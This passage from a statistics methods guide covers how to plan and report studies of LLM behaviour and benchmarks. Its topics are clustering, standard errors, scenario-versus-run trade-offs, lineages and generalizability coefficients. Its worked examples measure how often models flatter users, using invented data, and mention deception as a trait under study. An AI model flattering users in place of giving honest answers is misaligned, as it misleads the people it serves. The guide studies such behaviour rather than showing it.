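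A bootstrap that drew 500 single tasks would separate the effects of the two changes. Until someone runs one, the fall from 13 systems to 4 isn't good evidence that clustering made the ranking more certain. Twelve repositories are also too few for a reliable result, and Xu and colleagues describe the comparison as a stress test.

Clustering had the more familiar effect of increasing uncertainty on Tau2 Telecom, which has 114 customer-service tasks in three categories. The leading system came first in 94% of resamples when tasks were the units, but in only 76% when categories were. The estimate of how much it benefited from luck rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points. The system's lead probably varies between categories, but three categories are too few to estimate by how much.

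### When to expect a large change

Clustering increases the standard error of a model's average score most when each cluster has many rows and those rows are very similar. A high value of one factor can offset a low value of the other. The questions in RACE-H had an intraclass correlation of only 0.09, which hardly mattered with three questions per passage. In a behaviour study with 200 runs per scenario, the same correlation would make the standard error that accounts for clustering more than four times the one that ignores it.

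The uncertainty of a comparison depends on how much the difference varies between clusters. That variation added little uncertainty to the leaderboard result, but in the flattery study the gap between the two models ranged from −8 to 60 points across clusters.

Similarity within clusters can cancel out of a comparison only if each cluster contributes to both sides, as the templates did in GSM-Symbolic. In the rating-stage study, each lineage contributed to only one side.

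When clusters contribute to both sides of a comparison, a researcher can calculate the difference within each cluster. If these differences vary no more than the noise within clusters would produce, accounting for clustering will probably change the result little. With very few clusters, however, this check can easily miss real variation.

All the benchmarks above measure capabilities, so their results may not carry over to trait studies. The same maths questions are often hard for different models, which is why pairing removes so much variation. The situations that prompt flattery or deception may differ more from model to model, so the small change in the MMLU comparison isn't a safe guide to how much a trait comparison would change. Most of these benchmarks also have dozens or hundreds of clusters, far more than the number of scenarios in a typical behaviour study.

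Two trait results discussed earlier, on start-up investments by founder name and on reassurance in place of practical help, became much weaker when the unit of analysis was the name or the model. Both studies had many rows per cluster, and each name or model appeared on only one side of the comparison, so differences between names or models did not cancel out.

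## Planning and reporting a study: more runs, more scenarios or more lineages

Researchers can use the variances that explain one study's standard error to predict the standard error of a planned study. Suppose the researcher who compared models A and B on flattery wants to repeat the comparison with the same budget, 200 runs per model. They could again run eight scenarios 25 times each, or write more scenarios and run each one fewer times.

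### Spreading the runs over more scenarios

The observed gap in a scenario differs from the average gap because of the interaction, with variance $\sigma_d^2$, and the sampling error in the two models' rates, with variance $(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)/m$ for $m$ runs per scenario. These two parts are independent, so their variances add up, and averaging over $S$ scenarios divides the total by $S$:

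$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{S}\left(\sigma_d^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{m}\right) = \frac{\sigma_d^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{Sm}$$

In the flattery data, the interaction variance is about 0.048 and the two run variances add up to 0.384. Each model has $Sm$ runs. With 200 runs per model, the last term is 0.384/200 however the researcher divides them among scenarios, but the interaction term shrinks with every added scenario.

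| Scenarios | Runs per scenario | Runs per model | Standard error | Chance of detecting a true 16-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25 | 200 | 8.9 points | 34% |
| 8 | 100 | 800 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 8 | unlimited | unlimited | 7.7 | 43% |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 6.6 | 64% |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 5.6 | 80% |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 4.6 | 93% |

(The last column gives the approximate power of a paired t-test at the 5% level.)

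In 2014, Westfall, Kenny and Judd described the same ceiling for psychology experiments. When participants respond to a sample of stimuli, such as words or faces, adding participants raises power only up to a maximum that depends on the number of stimuli. In a behaviour study, scenarios correspond to stimuli and runs to participants.

The design with 200 scenarios has the smallest standard error, but it gives little information about any one scenario. With only one run of each model per scenario, the difference in each scenario is −100, 0 or +100 points, and the researcher can't separate the interaction from run noise. Separating them requires at least two runs per scenario, so 40 scenarios with five runs each may be the more useful design.

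Scenarios also cost more than runs. If writing and checking a scenario costs as much as $c$ pairs of runs (one run from each model), a given budget buys the smallest standard error when

$$m = \sqrt{c \times \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{\sigma_d^2}}.$$

The ratio of variances in the flattery data is 8. If a scenario costs as much as three pairs of runs, the best number is five runs per scenario. The original 25 runs per scenario would be best if a scenario cost as much as 78 pairs. For short conversations with a cheap model, an expert's hour on a scenario might cost as much as a thousand pairs, and the formula gives about 90 runs per scenario. That is sensible because the runs cost almost nothing, but they still can't replace additional scenarios.

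### When more runs do help

Extra runs help more when a study already has many questions and only one answer to each. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on capability benchmarks. Run noise was usually larger than the variation across questions in the gap between two models. On HumanEval, which has 164 questions, a paired comparison with one answer per question can detect a gap of about 8 points. Averaging many answers to each question lowers that to between 2 and 4 points.

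The flattery data fit this pattern. With one run per scenario, run noise would be eight times the interaction variance, so the first few repeats would help a lot. But after 25 runs, noise makes up only a quarter of the variance.

For a study with one answer per question, Wang also suggests a rule that needs no pilot data. The variance of the difference between two models on a question is often close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is one model's accuracy. Applied to model A with 200 scenarios, the rule gives a standard error of 3.5 points instead of 4.6. This is too low because flattery in A and B is only weakly correlated across scenarios, whereas models tend to get the same questions wrong. A researcher planning a trait study should therefore run a pilot instead of using the rule.

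Messing compared repeats with new questions on MMLU, which has an answer key to measure error against. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a strategy that used pilot estimates to choose between adding questions, wordings or repeats. In the AILuminate safety data, going from one judge and one wording to three of each cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

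### More scenarios can't replace lineages

For the rating-stage study, suppose the claim covers new lineages and new scenarios. With the variance components assumed earlier for that study, $L$ lineages in each group and $S$ scenarios, the squared standard error in squared points is

$$SE^2 = \frac{2 \times 51.5}{L} + \frac{350}{S} + \frac{2 \times 100}{LS}.$$

Adding scenarios shrinks the last two terms but not the first. These are the standard errors if the number of runs in each scenario stays the same.

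| Lineages in each group | 8 scenarios | 40 scenarios | Unlimited scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.3 points | 6.7 points | 5.9 points |
| 6 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 12 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

With eight scenarios, adding more scenarios first is better, because doubling the lineages lowers the standard error only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. But with six lineages in total, even unlimited scenarios would leave a standard error of 5.9 points. A t-test on the lineage averages would then detect a true gap of 14 points only about 44% of the time, compared with about 86% with six lineages in each group.

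Twelve separate lineages may be hard to find, even though public leaderboards list thousands of models. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They warn that many entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, and that treating them as independent makes results look too precise.

A comparison within lineages is often more practical. In the invented data, comparing checkpoints from before and after the rating stage gave a standard error of 1.5 points with only three lineages. This works only if the developers release such checkpoints. If they don't, and the researcher can't add lineages, it is best to limit the claim to the models tested.

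### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement, extends these calculations to any number of sources of variation. A researcher first does a generalizability study, which estimates a variance for each source, such as models, scenarios, wordings, judges and runs, and for their interactions. The researcher then does a decision study, dividing each variance by the number of levels that a planned design would average over. The formulas for the flattery and rating-stage studies are simple examples of this second step.

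Researchers often summarise the result as a generalizability coefficient, the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between the things they are comparing. For models that all face the same scenarios, it is

$$G = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{S} + \dfrac{\sigma_R^2}{Sm}},$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance of the models' true averages, $\sigma_{MS}^2$ is the model-by-scenario interaction for one model and $\sigma_R^2$ is the run noise. A coefficient near 1 means that another set of scenarios would rank the models in nearly the same order. The general difficulty of a scenario doesn't appear, because it affects every model equally.

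Two models are too few to estimate $\sigma_M^2$, so we assume that the true averages of a larger group have a standard deviation of 10 points. The other two variances are 0.024 and 0.192, half of their values for a difference between two models. Eight scenarios with 25 runs each then give a coefficient of 0.72. Unlimited runs on the same eight scenarios would raise it to 0.77, while 40 scenarios with five runs each would raise it to 0.87.

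A high coefficient can be misleading if it compares different things from those the claim is about. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) counted the brands that models named in their answers. Across 250 different questions, five runs gave a coefficient of 0.96. For five versions of one question about gifts, the coefficient was 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.52. The 250 questions probably differed far more in how many brands they called for, so a few runs were enough to tell them apart. The 0.96 is therefore not evidence that a ranking of models would hold for new questions.

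The number of runs needed for a coefficient of 0.80 is four times the run variance divided by the variance between the things compared. For the 250 questions, that is less than one run. For the gift question, a coefficient of 0.27 at five runs implies 54 runs, with an interval that starts at about 18 and has no upper limit. An earlier version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs. Żatuchin withdrew those recommendations because the results behind them matched the output of a synthetic data generator, and now recommends using a pilot study to choose the number.

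Repeating a prompt can produce a perfect reliability coefficient that means very little. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a model scored 20 responses twice and gave the same scores both times. The reliability was 1.000, but a consistently bad judge would have had the same result. In a simulation of a judge whose scores changed only with the wording of its instructions, varying the wording gave a more informative coefficient of 0.865.

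At the other extreme, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reports a coefficient of 0.000 for an overall safety ranking, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.752. The study tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds (programs that organise a model's work into steps). The order of the models reversed between benchmarks, and the post concludes that no overall score from these data is reliable.

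The reversals are a good reason to report each benchmark separately. But the interval is too wide to show that an overall ranking is worthless, because it includes a coefficient of 0.75, which would make the ranking fairly dependable. Although the study had 62,808 observations, the relevant sample sizes for this question are six models and four benchmarks.

### Plans based on small pilots

Variance estimates from a small pilot are equally uncertain. If the researcher leaves scenarios 1 and 2 out of the flattery data, the estimated interaction variance falls from 0.048 to zero. Even if all eight differences come from a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the interaction variance runs from about 0.01 to 0.25. The standard error with 40 scenarios of five runs could then be from 5 to 9 points. Adding scenarios would still be at least as good as adding runs of the same ones, but the researcher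 can't be sure how much it would help.

Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, shows how much a result can depend on one level of a factor. A classifier scored 12,933 answers about 20 brands in eight languages. Language accounted for 26% of the variance, but only 5% when English was left out. Leaving out any other language hardly changed the 26% figure.

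The classifier rated 36% of the English answers as negative, compared with less than 1% of the others. English was also the only one of the eight languages in the classifier's documented sentiment training data, so the difference may come from the scoring rather than the answers. A researcher who saw only the 26% might add more languages to the next study when it would be better to check the classifier. An earlier version of Żatuchin's paper also recommended how to divide a budget between repeats, prompts and languages. Żatuchin removed that advice, partly because it extrapolated from three prompts and had no uncertainty intervals.

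It is therefore best to check a plan against several plausible values of the interaction variance. If the study would be too small only at the largest value, the researcher can start with 20 scenarios, re-estimate the variance and then decide how many more to write. They should base that decision on the variance alone, because stopping as soon as the gap becomes significant would produce too many false positives.

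### A few careful scenarios or many cheap ones

The formulas assume that new scenarios are independent and measure the trait just as well as the existing ones. Either assumption may fail if a language model quickly writes 200 scenarios.

Suppose the 200 scenarios fall into 20 families of ten, and the gaps in any two scenarios from the same family have a correlation of 0.5. The interaction term is then 5.5 times as large, which raises the standard error from 4.6 points to 5.7. That is about as precise as 40 independent scenarios with five runs each. If every family consisted of ten exact copies, the design would be equivalent to 20 scenarios with ten runs each. Near-copies therefore reduce the value of the larger set but don't eliminate it, as long as the researcher clusters on families.

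Such dependence can remain in established tests. After accounting for the models' underlying abilities, Hardy and colleagues found that some leaderboard questions were still related.

Quickly written scenarios might also vary more in how well they bring out the trait, but this alone is rarely a reason to prefer a few carefully written ones. The interaction variance would have to be five times as large before 40 quickly written scenarios with five runs each became as imprecise as the original eight with 25.

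The objection is much stronger if easily produced scenarios measure something different from realistic ones. If they are so artificial that models A and B behave more alike in them, the average gap might shrink from 16 points to 8. With 200 scenarios and a standard error of 4.6 points, that gap would be 1.7 standard errors, slightly less than the 1.8 in the original study. The estimate would also be wrong for realistic scenarios, and adding more artificial ones would not correct it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, likewise distinguishes reliability from validity, which is whether a test measures what it should.

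In the scaffolding study, five models gave unbiased answers to 83% of multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and their scores differed by up to 8.4 points. When they answered the same questions in their own words, 99.2% of their answers were unbiased and their scores differed by less than 2.5 points. Multiple-choice questions are easier to score, but adding thousands of them would only measure more precisely a difference that mostly disappears in the other format.

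A reasonable compromise is to carefully write roughly eight scenarios, generate 40 more and compare the gap in the two sets. With the variances from the flattery study, the difference between the two gaps would have a standard error of about 10 points. This check can reveal only a large discrepancy, so someone should also read a random sample of the generated scenarios and remove those that don't fit the definition, before seeing how the models respond.

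### What current software leaves to the user

The evalci library for Python can resample whole clusters and run exact sign-flip tests on up to 12 items. Chandrahas built it around a results table with columns for the item, model and score, and optional columns for the subset and repeat. The table has no standard column for lineage, so the user has to add one and average the results by lineage before testing. The library's power calculator uses either a formula for two percentages or a simulation in which both models share one difficulty setting. For a study with repeated runs, the formula for $SE^2$ above is a better guide.

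The R package vitals runs evaluations and produces a table ready for a mixed model. In its guide to analysing the results, tidyverse compares three models on 25 questions about R, with three runs of each. The test for any difference between the models gives p = 0.86 with one run per question, and p = 0.27 with all three runs and a random intercept for each question.

Like the random-intercept model of the flattery data, that analysis doesn't let the gap between models vary from question to question. A user who wants to generalise to new questions should add a model-by-question term, written `(1|id:LLM)` in the guide's notation.

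Options for analysing several crossed or nested factors include the R package lme4, which Messing used to estimate variance components, and UK AISI's HiBayES. Fitting these models can be difficult when a factor has few levels. In the sentiment study, the fits produced numerical warnings that the original script had suppressed. It is better to keep these warnings on.

Users of any of these tools still have to decide which scenarios share a source, which models form a lineage and which of these factors to treat as random.

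### What to report

A report on a behaviour study should include the following, so that readers can see how much independent evidence the study has and repeat the analysis with another unit.

1. The number of lineages, models, scenarios, wordings per scenario and runs per wording. The report should also state who or what wrote the scenarios, and which ones share a template.
2. The target of inference. For scenarios, this means a definition clear enough for someone else to write more of them. For models, it means exact versions, dates and settings, or a description of the lineages they stand for.
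3. The unit of analysis, the reason for choosing it and whether the researcher chose it before seeing the results.
4. The result under each defensible unit, with the claim that it supports. For the flattery study, the interval is 7 to 25 points for these eight scenarios and −5 to 37 for scenarios of this kind.
5. The result for every scenario and lineage, with the number of runs behind it. Averages can hide opposite effects. In the scaffolding study, each scaffold raised the average share of answers that didn't flatter the user by 2.1 to 2.5 points. But one scaffold lowered the share from 49% to 32% for Claude Opus and raised it from 11% to 30% for Llama 4. Separate results also let other researchers estimate the interaction variance when they plan a follow-up.
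6. A conclusion that is no wider than the analysis. For the flattery study, it could read: "Model A flattered users more often than model B in these eight scenarios (45% against 29% of runs). The scenarios varied too much to show whether A would also do so on average in other scenarios of this kind."
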